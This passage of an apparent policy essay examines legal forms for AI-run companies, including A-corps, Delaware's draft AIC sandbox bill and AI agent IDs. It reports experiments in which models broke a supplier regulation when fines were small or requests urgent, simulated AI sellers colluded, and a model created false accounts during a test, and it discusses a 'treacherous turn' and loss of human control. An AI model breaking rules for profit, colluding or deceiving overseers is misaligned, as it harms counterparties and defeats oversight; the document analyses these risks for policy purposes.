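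Selection also favors companies whose AIs work well together, so a well-coordinated fraud might outlast an honest business whose agents cooperate poorly. Arbel and colleagues rely on lawsuits to make harmful behavior unprofitable, but that requires victims to discover the harm, prove it and collect damages. Hoel and Aguirre's example of a $1 million gain with a 10% chance of a $5 million fine applies to an A-corp as much as to any other company, because the expected fine is only $500,000.

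Many human businesses survive for decades with departments that work against each other, because they sell something people want. An owner could also keep funding an A-corp whose members are badly matched. No A-corp exists yet, so nobody can measure how long selection against such companies would take.

### How AI agents respond to penalties

In *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, soniafpearson cites the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who has asked what anyone could do to an entity with no money to lose and no body to imprison. The essay also quotes Shruti Rajagopalan of George Mason University's Mercatus Center, who says that "only humans respond to the incentives the law creates".

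An A-corp would give an AI money to lose, but it is an open question whether losing it would change what the AI does. Arbel and colleagues claim only that an AI acts in ways that tend to bring about particular results and adapts when circumstances change. They do not claim that it fears punishment or feels disappointed, so they deny that they are treating AIs too much like humans. They built an online simulation so that skeptics could watch language models react to changing legal incentives, but their article gives no figures from it.

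Other experiments give figures, and their results are mixed. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve models as a company's purchasing assistant. The cheapest supplier charged $2,800 but had no environmental certificate, while the cheapest certified one charged $5,200. The assistant's instructions mentioned a state regulation that required a certified supplier. Some versions of the instructions added that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400, exactly what the company would save by breaking the rule. The table shows how often the models obeyed.

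| Model | No fine mentioned | Small, unlikely fine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen 3.5 Flash, Nemotron 3 Super, Minimax M2.7, Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% each | 100% each |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 96% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100% | 93% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 88% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 96% | 84% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83% | 62% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% |

Each figure comes from at most 25 attempts, so the smaller differences may be chance, though the large drops are less likely to be. Gemini went back to 100% when the fine was $7,200 and an audit was likely, which is how an agent that weighs costs against benefits would behave. Such an agent may treat a small fine as the price of breaking the rule. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a well-known study in which parents picked up their children late from daycare more often after the centers introduced a fine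 for it.

A court that fines an A-corp too little could therefore do more harm than good, and the right amount depends on the model. Across all fine levels and wordings of the rule, compliance ranged from 43.5% for the worst model to 89.5% for the best. The wording strongly affected some models. When the instructions said that the state had enacted a regulation covering such purchases, but not that it required certified suppliers, Grok's compliance fell from 100% to 60% with no fine mentioned and to 8% with the small fine.

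Telling Grok that a similar company had been fined raised its compliance from 8% to 92%. So a fine on one A-corp might influence the same model in other companies, provided its instances there were told about it. But with the same wording and the same small fine, every model's compliance fell to 9% or less when the employee making the request said it was urgent. An A-corp's AIs would face deadlines far more often than lawsuits.

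Penalties succeeded most clearly in *Institutional AI* (2026), which reports on simulated markets where AI sellers could collude to keep profits high. With 90 runs per condition, severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without rules, 44.4% with only written rules, and 5.6% when an institution enforced the rules with sanctions, including monetary ones. A real regulator would have to detect the collusion before punishing anyone, and detection may be the harder task.

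Punishment by other players did not make AI agents more cooperative in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026). Players in groups of four each received 20 tokens a round and chose how many to put into a shared pot. The chance to punish each other raised humans' contributions in the final round by about 12 tokens but lowered AI agents' contributions by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens. Some of the AI agents punished whoever had contributed most conspicuously, so the drop may have been due as much to how they punished as to how they responded to punishment.

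Hyland-Wood and colleagues found that penalties did not deter one agent, Anchor. Agents in their simulated town could punch, intimidate or rob each other and set fire to buildings, and a victim or witness could report them. In five runs, reports succeeded about as often as police clear up similar crimes in New South Wales, and the agents committed 154 crimes. In five others, a signed record of every act could prove any genuine report, and the agents committed 118. Anchor received 54 of the 57 sanctions. The median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time.

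Anchor's instructions told it to create conflict, and it treated being reported as more conflict. This fits the theory that a penalty works only if it obstructs the agent's goal. But it also shows why fining a company may not be enough, because a fine may hardly obstruct the goal of whatever runs the company.

The penalties were also too weak to be a fair test. An agent gained 80 points of influence from an intimidation and lost 210 if a report of it was proven. But agents reported only about a third of crimes, so the expected loss was about 70 points even when proof was certain. An agent that cared only about points would have kept offending too. The other nine agents committed 28 crimes when proof depended on witnesses and 11 when it was certain. They had also been told that proof was certain, and that alone may explain the drop.

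These results contradict the claim that only humans respond to legal incentives, but they don't show that a court could rely on AIs to do so. The most dependable method in the simulated town was to block crimes before they happened, which refused 341 attempts and allowed no crimes in 18 runs. All three researchers helped design the blocking system, though they published their plans in advance and reported every run. Their review of other experiments includes a similar finding from a marketplace of 18 agents, where a mediator that guaranteed both sides of a trade did better than sanctions or a court.

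An A-corp's tokens would block actions in the same way. A $100 limit stops a $140 order regardless of the AI's goals, so this part of the proposal doesn't depend on thick identity. But someone has to foresee which actions to forbid. In one run where the rules capped the number of crimes of each type, agents that had reached the cap on intimidation started punching people.

### Later betrayal and the loss of human control

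Some AI safety researchers worry about a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it is powerful enough to pursue other goals. Letting AIs run companies could help them gather the resources for one. Arbel and colleagues reply that a misaligned AI would want resources anyway, and that an A-corp makes it acquire them where the state can see and confiscate them. Rebellion would also be less attractive to an AI that could lawfully accumulate wealth and spend it on its goals. Other A-corps, which benefit from trade and order, would have reason to help stop one that turned violent.

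Visibility helps, but only if the authorities act in time. An AI waiting for its chance would obey the law in the meantime, and its company would look like any other successful company. The hope that A-corps would restrain each other assumes that they have different goals, which is doubtful if most of them run on a few models. Arbel and colleagues suggest that governments could require developers to train models in different ways, so that the models don't all have the same goals.

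A second worry is that humans would gradually lose control of the economy as A-corps grew rich. Arbel and colleagues answer that the profits from automation will go to somebody, and without A-corps that may well be the few companies that develop the technology. Governments could tax A-corps and use the money to support people who lose their jobs, or to pay everyone a basic income. High taxes might distort an AI's behavior less than a person's, because an AI may have no leisure to choose over work. Voters could keep A-corps out of critical sectors, or let them grow only as they built up a good record.

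Harari has warned that making AI-run companies legal persons would give AI a master key to our financial, economic and political systems. On the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib reply that AI agents are entering those systems anyway, and that an A-corp with disclosed owners and revocable credentials would restrain the agents. This reply depends on humans keeping political control. As Hoel points out, American companies can spend money to influence elections, so rich A-corps might help choose the politicians who decide how to tax them. A legislature could forbid this spending by A-corps if it acted before they became influential and the courts allowed it.

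### Why registration would have to be mandatory

Arbel and colleagues expect many businesses to prefer dealing with registered A-corps. A lender wants to know that a borrower will still exist next year, and an A-corp that lasts can build a reputation. But they do not think this preference is enough, because some victims never choose whom they deal with. A pedestrian, for example, cannot check the credentials of the AI driving toward her. An AI might also present forged credentials, and some customers, such as money launderers, prefer a seller that nobody can identify. Other customers would rather not check, because checking costs money and they can't be blamed for what they don't know.

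The theory of thick identity also depends on compulsory registration. If AIs could buy computing power without an A-corp, losing their A-corp would hardly matter to them, and they would have little reason to guard its master key.

Arbel and colleagues would eventually require AI agents to use a registered A-corp for economically significant acts, and require businesses to check the agents' credentials, much as banks must check their customers' identities. A business that failed to check might share liability for harm the agent caused. As with a credit card, a shop could confirm that the credentials were valid without learning the owner's name, and investigators could still identify the owner. A milder law would cover only certain activities, such as finance, health care and driving.

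The law professor Lynn LoPucki, who wants to ban algorithms from running businesses, expects such companies to move to whichever country regulates them least. Arbel and colleagues answer that large countries could require registration for access to their markets and to computing power. This could work well for companies that need American customers or data centers, but less well for an agent running an open model on its owner's hardware.

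The register would need an honest operator. Hyland-Wood and colleagues divided their agents among three organizations and let one of them keep the only record of what happened. When that organization cheated, it rejected all 42 complaints against its own side and upheld all 55 of its false reports against innocent agents. The same tricks failed when each organization checked the record for itself. A government's register would probably be more trustworthy than a competitor's, but outsiders would still need a way to audit it.

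An AI agent could also avoid the system by pretending to be a person. The proposal would add no new identity checks for humans who buy things for themselves, so a shop would ask for A-corp credentials only if it knew or suspected that its customer was an AI.

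## Companies without human managers in existing and proposed law

Nobody has set up an A-corp, but an AI agent already manages at least one ordinary shop. At Andon Market in San Francisco, an agent called Luna chooses the stock, sets prices, runs daily operations, hires employees and posts monthly updates to the shop's blog. The shop opened in April 2026 as an experiment in how much of a retail business AI can manage by itself, according to *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026).

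Luna makes the decisions, including who to hire, but American law doesn't treat it as a person, so a human or a company has to employ the staff, hold the lease and own the stock. If Luna orders 300 candles, the candle maker's contract is with that human or company, because Luna is only the buyer's electronic agent under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act. An unpaid employee would sue that same human or company.

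A company that uses an AI normally has human owners who can dismiss the AI. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argues that American law already allows companies with no human owners.

### Bayern's company with no members

Bayern set out the argument in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014). It concerns limited liability companies (LLCs), whose owners are called members. The members govern an LLC through an operating agreement, a private contract in which they can choose nearly all of the company's rules. Suppose Mary wants a program to run an LLC. In outline, she would do the following:

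1. She forms the LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement that commits the company to act on the program's output. If the program selects a supplier, the company must buy from that supplier.
3. She gives the company money and whatever else the program needs.
4. She withdraws, under a term of the agreement that keeps the company going without her.

The program still has no rights of its own, but the company can own property, make contracts and sue, and no person is left who has the authority to make the company ignore the program.

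Mary's withdrawal is the most disputed step. The Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, on which many states base their laws, dissolves an LLC that has had no members for 90 consecutive days. Bayern thinks an operating agreement can override this rule, because the Act doesn't list it among the rules an agreement cannot change. Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who writes about AI, rejects Bayern's reading in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018). The Act defines an operating agreement as an agreement of the members, and the 90 days seem meant to give a dead owner's heirs time to find a successor. A judge could easily conclude that the legislature never meant to let a company exist permanently without members.

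Bayern has also suggested a way around the 90-day rule. Mary could form two LLCs, make each a member of the other, and withdraw from both. Each company would then have a member, though not a human one. A judge who wanted to reject the arrangement would need some other reason, such as that it was a sham.

The operating agreement also has to specify which program controls the company. If it identifies the program by its exact file, the first software update leaves the company without a program to make its decisions. If it refers to whatever runs on a certain server, anyone who breaks into the server controls the company. Mary could correct such a mistake while she was a member, but not after she withdrew.

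Mary could take the first three steps and then, instead of withdrawing, pay no attention while a program runs the company from day to day. The AI entrepreneur John Nay argued in *Science* in 2023 that several states have no clear legal bar to a company run entirely by an AI agent (recounted in Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026, *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*). However, a sole member can normally rewrite the operating agreement, so the program would be in charge only as long as Mary allowed it.

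### Cheap companies and competing states

In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), Lynn LoPucki accepts Bayern's conclusion and finds it alarming. Anyone can form a company quickly and cheaply, usually without telling the state who will control it. American states therefore don't know which of their companies a program controls, and would struggle to enforce a ban on such companies. A company can also change its legal home without moving its business, so if one state outlawed companies run by AI, their founders could register them in another.

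States also have a financial reason to welcome companies without human managers. More than 2 million companies have their legal home in Delaware, and their taxes and fees bring in over $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue, according to Spotlight Delaware. A state that turned away a popular new type of company could lose similar income to other states.

LoPucki expects companies controlled by algorithms to do best at first in crime and terrorism, where they have the greatest advantage over human-controlled companies. The threat of prison can deter a human fraudster but not a program. Registration would also give the program a respectable identity, because a bank or customer would see a company name and have no particular reason to suspect that no human was in charge.

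This argument is weaker for crimes that don't need a company. A program can hold cryptocurrency without one, so registering a company mainly helps a criminal program that needs a bank account, a warehouse or business customers. LoPucki's claim that states don't know who controls the companies they register is harder to dispute, since a Delaware corporation's certificate doesn't even have to name its owners.

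### Companies governed by smart contracts

Some states have passed laws for companies that software partly governs, but legislators wrote them for decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs) rather than for AI systems. A DAO is a group that makes decisions through smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers share. For example, members might vote on a payment, which the smart contract sends if enough of them agree. If a DAO has no recognized legal form, a court may treat its members as partners who are personally liable for its debts.

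In 2021, Wyoming passed a law letting an LLC register as a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO). As first passed, the law let the founders choose whether members or an algorithm would manage the company, but it allowed an algorithm only if its smart contracts could be updated. The founders also had to give the state a public identifier for any smart contract that directly managed the company. A Wyoming DAO dissolves if it takes no action and approves no proposal for a year. Tennessee passed a similar law in 2022, under which members or a smart contract can manage the company.

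In both states the legal person is the company, not its software. But Wyoming's identifier links the company to a particular piece of code, which ordinary company law doesn't do. Anyone can look up a smart contract on the blockchain and check whether it has changed.

The same method would work poorly for an AI agent. Suppose a smart contract releases money whenever a language model approves an invoice. The identifier shows which rule controls the payment, but not which model approved it or what instructions the model had. The owner could replace the model without changing the contract. Quinn notes that several states have laws for companies governed through blockchain software, and that Delaware's proposal stands out because it would specifically let AI agents be managers.

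### Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company

The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft bill dated June 2, 2026, would create the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), which an AI agent would manage. The bill came from a subcommittee chaired by Patrick Callahan. After the state legislature passed House Joint Resolution 7, the Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025) formed the subcommittee to draft rules for testing AI agents in corporate governance.

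AICs would exist only inside a regulatory sandbox, a program in which businesses try something new under supervision and can ask for exemptions from some rules. An applicant would describe the business it wanted to test and the risks to the public. If a state committee approved, the applicant would form an AIC, become its only member, and then have 24 months to complete the test.

Mary could not apply in her own name because the sandbox admits only entities organized under Delaware law, even though the bill's definition of a member includes individuals. If Mary Inc. were a Delaware company, it could apply and become the member.

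Andon Market might not qualify either. The bill allows an AIC to test its business only with a "counterparty", which must be an entity, and it defines "entity" to exclude individuals. Read literally, the bill would let an AIC sell candles to a hotel but not to an individual customer. The drafters may not have intended this, because other parts of the bill deal with consumer protection.

The bill rules out Bayern's company with no members. An AIC that has no member dissolves, and its operating agreement cannot change this. One AIC also cannot be the member of another, so two AICs cannot own each other.

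### Which AI is the manager?

The Delaware General Assembly draft defines an AI agent as a software system that perceives its environment, makes autonomous decisions and acts on "specific, predetermined goals" without routine human supervision. The definition doesn't mention weights, a version or a developer, so it could describe one instance of Claude, a thousand instances, or an orchestrator with sub-agents from several providers. The reference to predetermined goals also fits poorly with an agent that chooses many of its own intermediate goals.

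The table shows what different records would reveal if Mary Inc. formed an AIC.

| Record | Who could see it | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate of formation | Anyone | The AIC's name, Mary Inc. as its member, its purpose, and the fact that an AI agent manages it |
| Notice to counterparties | Businesses that deal with the AIC | Mary Inc.'s name and contact details, and a registration number |
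| Operating agreement | Mary Inc., the AIC and anyone they showed it to | A summary of the AI's "structure, abilities, and training" |
| Log of actions | Mary Inc., and state officials on request | A signed record of each action the AI took as manager |

The certificate must contain specified information and "may not include other information", so Mary Inc. could not put the model's name on it.

The operating agreement contains the most information about the AI, but its summary of the AI could be vague. Mary Inc. could change the AI's structure, abilities and training without amending the agreement, as long as the summary stayed correct. For example, the summary "a large language model trained on text, with tools for buying supplies" would still be correct if Mary Inc. replaced Claude with GPT.

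Replacing the AI altogether would be nearly as simple. If the AIC had no manager, Mary Inc. would have to designate a new AI agent within 30 days and run the business itself in the meantime. A court could dissolve an AIC that had gone without an AI agent for at least 30 days. But the bill doesn't require a public filing when the agent changes, so the register would look the same before and after. The state committee could require participants to report such changes as a condition of approval.

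The signed log would show what the AI did, which would help a claimant in an ordinary dispute about an order. It might not show which instance acted, because the bill accepts as a signature any electronic symbol or process that the signer uses to adopt the record. The bill's signing requirement is only a duty to keep records, whereas an A-corp would be bound only by signed acts. The AI is an agent of the AIC, and ordinary legal principles fill the gaps in the bill, so a supplier whose server the AI had broken into could sue the AIC even if the AI had signed nothing.

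The bill requires an AIC to have a registered agent, a person or firm in Delaware that accepts legal papers for it, and this agent must have instructions for sending notices to the AI. But a notice would reach whatever software was managing the company when the notice arrived. If Mary Inc. replaced its model in June, a later warning about something the old model did in May would go to the new one.

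The bill identifies the company and the member but only describes the AI. Most of the bill's rules can be applied without establishing whether the AI is the same one as last month, because the AIC owes the debts either way.

It is less thorough about the humans involved. The public certificate would name Mary Inc., whose own certificate need not name Mary. The application must name an individual as a point of contact, and the registered agent must have contact details for a "member representative", who must also be human. Neither needs to own the business or understand the AI. State officials would probably know who Mary was, but a supplier might not. This would not satisfy Hoel and Aguirre, who want every company to have an identifiable human with real control.

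### What the AI knew and intended

Under the bill, the AI is not a legal person in the way the AIC is. It owns nothing, and the company owes the debts. But when the bill refers to the manager as a "person", the word includes an AI agent. The bill also binds the AI to the operating agreement, though only the member and the AIC can enforce that agreement. Under Kurki's bundle theory, the AI would have a few of the duties that make up legal personhood and hardly any of the rights.

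The bill presumes that the AI and the AIC know any fact that the AI "possesses, retains, or can derive" from its structure, abilities and training. It also presumes that the AI intended its actions and any consequences that an ordinarily prudent human could reasonably have foreseen. Suppose Mary's AIC sells a dog medicine that is dangerous to cats, and its AI tells a cat shelter that the medicine is safe. If information about the danger was in the AI's training data, the AIC would have to show that the AI didn't know about it, so the shelter wouldn't have to search a million pages of reasoning logs to prove that it did.

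These presumptions partly answer Hoel and Aguirre's worry that a machine corporation's guilt would be too hard to prove. They may even be too broad, because a capable model can derive a vast number of facts from its training, including many that no human manager would know or think of. A court might have to decide whether an AI "can derive" a fact that it works out in only one of fifty attempts.

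### The member's money and duties

Mary Inc. would have to put enough cash, or securities that can quickly be turned into cash, into the AIC to make and keep it "adequately capitalized". The AIC would have to be able to stay in business and pay its debts on time, and have enough capital for its kind of business. Its assets would have to exceed its debts by more than a minimum amount, and its cash would have to at least equal that minimum. The bill gives no figure for the minimum, which the Secretary of State would set.

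Suppose the minimum were $100,000, and the AIC had debts of $150,000 and assets of $300,000, of which $90,000 was cash. Its assets would be large enough, but it would be $10,000 short of cash. Mary Inc. would have to pay in at least that much, and a creditor could enforce this duty if it did not. Mary Inc. also could not withdraw profits if doing so would leave the AIC undercapitalized. If it knowingly withdrew too much, it would have to return the excess. Arbel and colleagues' A-corp has no comparable safeguard against an owner who takes out all the money, though the AIC's safeguard would protect creditors very little if the minimum were set too low.

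In return, Mary Inc. would get limited liability, which is broader in one respect than an ordinary company owner's. As long as the AIC was adequately capitalized, a claimant could not hold Mary Inc. liable solely because the AIC was its instrument or because of agency law, which are two common arguments for making an owner pay. If the AIC was undercapitalized when the harm occurred, the claimant could use these arguments but would still have to prove its case.

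Mary Inc. would also lose the protection if it used the AIC for fraud or a "willful violation of law", or if it allowed business that it knew or should have known was outside the AIC's stated purpose. The bill defines "willful" more loosely than the word suggests, to include any violation by someone who "knew or should have known" that the law prohibited that kind of conduct.

It is unclear whose knowledge counts. Suppose the AI agrees with a competitor's AI to keep the price of bandages high, and Mary knows nothing about it. The AI presumably knew that price-fixing is illegal, since this would have been in its training data. But Mary Inc. is liable only if it "used" the AIC to break the law, and a court would have to decide whether letting the AI run the business counts as use.

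Mary Inc. would also owe the AIC duties of loyalty and care, and would have to sign a record of each action it took as a member. Under the June draft, only the member, Mary Inc., could bring a case in the AIC's name, though the AI might still run the defense if somebody sued the AIC. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, by contrast, describe an AIC that can sue and be sued at its AI agent's direction.

### Supervision, suspension and winding up

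Before dealing with a business, an AIC would have to disclose that it was part of a temporary test and when the test would end. It would also have to say that the state did not endorse it and that its owner had limited liability, and explain how to complain. A business that went ahead after this notice would agree to have any case about the transaction heard by Delaware's Court of Chancery, which specializes in company disputes. A stranger whom the AI injured would get no notice, because she would not have agreed to deal with it.

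The committee would have ten voting members. Four would be officials, each of whom could send a substitute: the Secretary of State (as chair), the Attorney General, the Chief Justice of the state Supreme Court and the head of the AI Commission. The Governor would appoint two lawyers and two AI experts, and the Secretary of State would appoint the other two members. The committee would normally have 30 days to decide on an application.

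Applicants could ask for exemptions from Delaware laws, regulations and licensing requirements, but an agency could veto exemptions from the rules it enforces. Civil damages, criminal law and consumer-protection law would still apply. A participant would have to report adverse events promptly, give officials any relevant records they asked for, and keep its records for at least two years after leaving the program.

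The Secretary of State, or someone the Secretary designates, would also administer the program. The administrator could suspend a participant immediately and order its AIC dissolved on "reasonable grounds to believe" that the participant had engaged in, or was about to engage in, conduct that justified these measures. Such conduct includes crimes, deceptive practices, activity outside the AIC's purpose, and anything "contrary to public policy or harmful to the interests of this State".

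These powers are broad, and officials could use them before any harm occurred. But they depend on what the participant does, and the participant is Mary Inc. rather than the AI. If the AI began breaking into servers without Mary's knowledge, the administrator would probably treat this as Mary Inc.'s activity, though the wording could be read differently.

When it applied, Mary Inc. would have to swear that it had the "technical and operational ability" to terminate its AI agent. It would also have to describe its emergency measures for stopping unauthorized activity. These are the parts of the bill aimed most directly at the AI. But the bill does not define termination or require Mary Inc. to delete anything, so switching off every running instance might be enough, even if Mary Inc. kept the agent's instructions and memory files.

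After dissolution, Mary Inc. would have to collect the AIC's assets, pay its debts and close its affairs, unless the court had good reason to appoint a receiver instead. The AIC could keep trading for a reasonable time if that made its assets worth more. It could set a deadline for known creditors, who would get at least 120 days to claim, and could publish a notice giving most other creditors three years. Mary Inc. would keep whatever was left, which might include the AI's memory files if the AIC owned them.

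### The case for the bill

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that prohibiting companies run by AI is unlikely to succeed. They want Delaware to "wrap AI in legal form" instead, so that the AI's conduct is traceable and victims have a defined target for their claims. Without a careful American option, they expect these companies to move offshore and onto anonymous networks beyond the reach of any court. They describe the sandbox as a way to learn how AI-managed companies behave before the legislature decides on permanent rules, while the companies are backed by capital and officials can shut them down.

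Callahan made a similar case at a June meeting, according to Spotlight Delaware. He said the investment bank Morgan Stanley was already giving AI agents access to stock-trading platforms. When agents' transactions go wrong, he said, no clear party is held accountable, which leaves ordinary people in Delaware with the problem.

This is a poor example of missing accountability, because a customer with a complaint could start with Morgan Stanley. Air Canada's customer also knew whom to sue. The argument is more persuasive for an agent whose owner nobody can find, but such an owner is the least likely to apply to a voluntary program that requires a name, a cash deposit and a record of every action. Arbel and colleagues would eventually make registration compulsory for this reason.

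The sandbox could still produce useful evidence, because no state knows how often an AI manager would overspend, ignore a creditor or exceed its company's purpose. Legislators would learn more from two years of signed logs from even a dozen AICs than they can from simulated towns. But the participants would be volunteers who knew the state was watching, so their record might look better than that of AI-run companies in general.

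### Objections to the bill

John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the corporate lawyer who principally drafted the bill, told Spotlight Delaware that companies would have a reason to join because they could test an autonomous business with a liability shield, which he compared to any other LLC. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that Andrew Baker, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, has called the shield too generous and said that its justification is not developed enough.

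Zeberkiewicz's comparison is fair up to a point, since Mary could already use an ordinary LLC to protect herself from her AI's debts. But no rule protects an ordinary LLC's owner from claims based on agency law whenever the company has enough capital. Supporters would need to explain why owners of AI-run companies should get more protection than owners of companies run by people. They could point to the capital requirements, which most ordinary companies don't face.

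The bill would also let an AIC pursue any lawful purpose except banking. When Spotlight Delaware asked whether an AI could run a small nuclear power plant, Zeberkiewicz said "fair enough", but added that he didn't think a company would do this in the real world. Federal law would still require a license for the plant. Much would also depend on the judgment of the committee, which could reject a dangerous proposal.

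Outsiders would find it hard to check that judgment. Records that participants submit to the administrator or committee would be exempt from Delaware's public-records law, and committee members would have to keep them confidential. Officials could share them with other agencies, and prosecutors could use them in court. The committee would have to publish a final report within six months of the last test. Until then, a supplier might not be able to find out that other suppliers had already complained about the same AIC.

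Some secrecy is reasonable, because applicants would hand over details of their software and their customers' data. But the bill keeps the whole record secret, including complaints and accidents as well as trade secrets. Courts would have little chance to correct mistakes, because the bill allows no appeal from the committee's decisions to admit or expel a participant.

The Secretary of State would have conflicting roles. She would chair the committee that admits AICs, appoint two of its members, set the minimum capital and act as administrator. If the administrator suspended a participant, the appeal would go to the committee she chairs. Each AIC would also pay the state $1,000 a year in tax. At a June meeting, Patibanda-Sanchez called a possible new type of company "a huge benefit to our state's revenues", Spotlight Delaware reports. LoPucki warned about this revenue incentive, though the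 amounts would be tiny during the test, since a thousand AICs would bring in only $1 million a year.

Nay, her co-author on the article promoting the bill, is the founder and chief executive of Norm Ai, which leads the public-private partnership developing the framework for companies that want to take part. A company that helps to shape the rules may want to sell services under them or apply to take part itself. States often consult businesses about new company laws, and Norm Ai's role doesn't show that anyone has acted improperly, but it makes it more important for outsiders to see how the committee reaches its decisions. The Chief Justice's position is also awkward, because the Delaware Supreme Court would hear appeals in disputes about companies that he or his designee had voted to admit.

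### Congress's inquiry and the bill's prospects

On October 26, 2026, James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, asking for documents about the AIC. The committee announced that it was investigating the "Potential for Harm, Lack of Transparency" in the plan, according to Targeted News Service. Comer sought details of safety assessments and of industry's involvement, and warned that the investigation could lead to federal legislation restricting state AI initiatives, according to TechSpot. Meyer's office said it was reviewing the letter.

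Meyer had been enthusiastic about the idea in April. After the billionaire Mark Cuban posted that a state should let anyone form a company with an AI agent and a stablecoin (a digital currency tied to the value of ordinary money), Meyer replied "On it!" and linked to Delaware's sandbox initiative.

Comer may not have time to finish the inquiry. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress on January 3, 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). Robert Garcia, a California Democrat, will then become the committee's chair (Sprunt, 2026, *House Democrat warns 13 Trump allies to save their records*). Garcia could continue the investigation or drop it.

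The bill was still a draft on November 19, and nobody had introduced it in the Delaware legislature. State Representative Cyndie Romer, who sits on the subcommittee that proposed it, expects the legislature to consider it in 2027. It needs a three-fifths majority in each house because it imposes a tax and fees. If it passes, companies might have to wait up to six months before they can apply. The law would expire three years after enactment unless the legislature extended it. Patibanda-Sanchez has said she wants to move the AIC from the sandbox into Delaware's ordinary law if the tests go well.

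## What accounts, keys and agent IDs can identify

Delaware's bill would create a new kind of company partly so that people harmed by an AI agent know whom to pursue. Better records might achieve this without creating a new legal person. For example, Blycha and colleagues want to register each AI agent as a legal object, much like a car, and tie it to at least one person or company that is responsible for it.

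This approach depends on linking an act to somebody. An investigator might find an account with an AI provider, a bank account, a cryptographic key or an ID issued for the agent itself, and each is evidence of something different.

### Accounts and keys

An account with an AI provider shows that someone agreed to the provider's terms and, usually, that someone paid. The name on the account may be no more reliable than an email address and a card number. The provider's logs of what the agent did can be more useful than the name.

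The account holder may not be the person who gave the agent its task. Suppose Mary rents her ordering agent from a software firm that runs it on Claude. Anthropic's records show the software firm's account, and only the firm knows that the agent was working for Mary. An investigator has to ask both companies, and gets stuck if the software firm is abroad or has deleted its records.

One system can also use several accounts to hide its identity. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that a model created false accounts during a test.

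A bank account is better evidence of who its holder is, because banks have to check. An American bank must collect a new customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number, and verify enough of this to be reasonably sure who the customer is. A company that opens an account normally has to name anyone who owns at least 25% of it and one person who controls it. If Mary Inc.'s agent pays for stolen drugs, a court can order the bank to reveal that Mary is behind the company.

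But the bank checked Mary, not her software. If a payment arrives with the right login, the bank usually can't tell whether Mary, her bookkeeper or an AI agent sent it. The checks also do little to catch people who lend their names. The student who takes $200 a month to pose as the controller of forty companies would pass because her passport is real.

A cryptographic signature shows only that the signer had access to the key. Two orders signed with the same person's key could have come from two different models, or from a thief. Some hardware prevents anyone from copying a key, but it still signs for any program that has access to the hardware.

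Leibo and colleagues suggest that a cryptographic address could identify an agent whose owner nobody can find. However, the address would identify only whoever holds the key, so another agent with the key would pass for the original, while a copy of the original that lacked the key would appear to be a different agent.

### An ID for each instance

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sets out an early proposal for identifying the agent itself. Each instance of an AI system, defined roughly as one user's chat session, would have its own ID. The paper compares this ID to an aircraft's tail number, which identifies one particular Boeing 747 and leads to its maintenance and incident history.

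They consider existing identifiers too coarse. A user account covers everything a customer's agents do. An API token, a code that lets a program use an online service, doesn't identify the agent at any other service. A request may include the AI system's name, but an attacker can put the same name in a fake request.

An ID would contain a unique string and information about the instance, which might include safety test results, past incidents, the system prompt and the name of the deployer (the company that runs the system for users). As a start, Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest a document describing the system, a database of its incidents, and links to any instances that created this one or that it created. The deployer would issue the ID, because it can usually see when a user starts a new session. It could withhold sensitive details, such as the user's identity, from everyone except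 the authorities.

Chan and colleagues give the example of a telephone scam. A user's agent starts several sub-agents, possibly with different AI companies, and each makes calls. The phone company records the sub-agents' IDs. When victims complain, the police trace these IDs back to the original agent and ask its deployer who the user is. Chan and colleagues concede that the police might find the user without IDs, by tracing internet addresses, though it could take longer. A scammer could also choose a deployer that issues no IDs, so the phone company might have to require an ID before connecting any calls.

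Scammers have no reason to show an ID voluntarily and honest users have little, so the proposal relies on others to require or encourage IDs. Governments could make banks collect them when AI agents move large sums. Websites could limit how fast agents without IDs may send requests, or let agents with IDs skip the tests meant to keep out bots. Large companies could refuse to deal with unidentified agents. Chan and colleagues cite secure web connections as a precedent. These became normal without central enforcement, partly because browsers warned people about sites that lacked them.

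People who run a model on their own hardware have no deployer to issue an ID. Chan and colleagues suggest that an automated service could issue one, like Let's Encrypt, which made it easy for websites to get security certificates. But a fraudster might get an ID just as easily, and it would reveal little unless the service checked who was asking.

An ID is also useful only if it belongs to the agent that presents it. Encryption can prevent an attacker from altering an ID on its way to a supplier. A digital signature can expose an ID forged in a deployer's name, and a technical link between an ID and the agent's output can reveal when a genuine ID has been attached to a different agent. Even with these protections, the information in an ID can be wrong, for instance because it is out of date. By April 2024, OpenAI had released several versions of GPT-4 without updating the document that described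 it.

### Why a matching ID doesn't prove it was the same AI

Even a genuine and accurate ID follows counting rules that somebody chose. The table applies Chan and colleagues' rules to Mary's ordering agent.

| What happens | Mary's accounts and payment key | The agent's ID |
|---|---|---|
| The provider replaces the model | Stay the same | Changes, at least in the part that identifies the system |
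| Mary runs twelve instances at once | Stay the same | Twelve different IDs |
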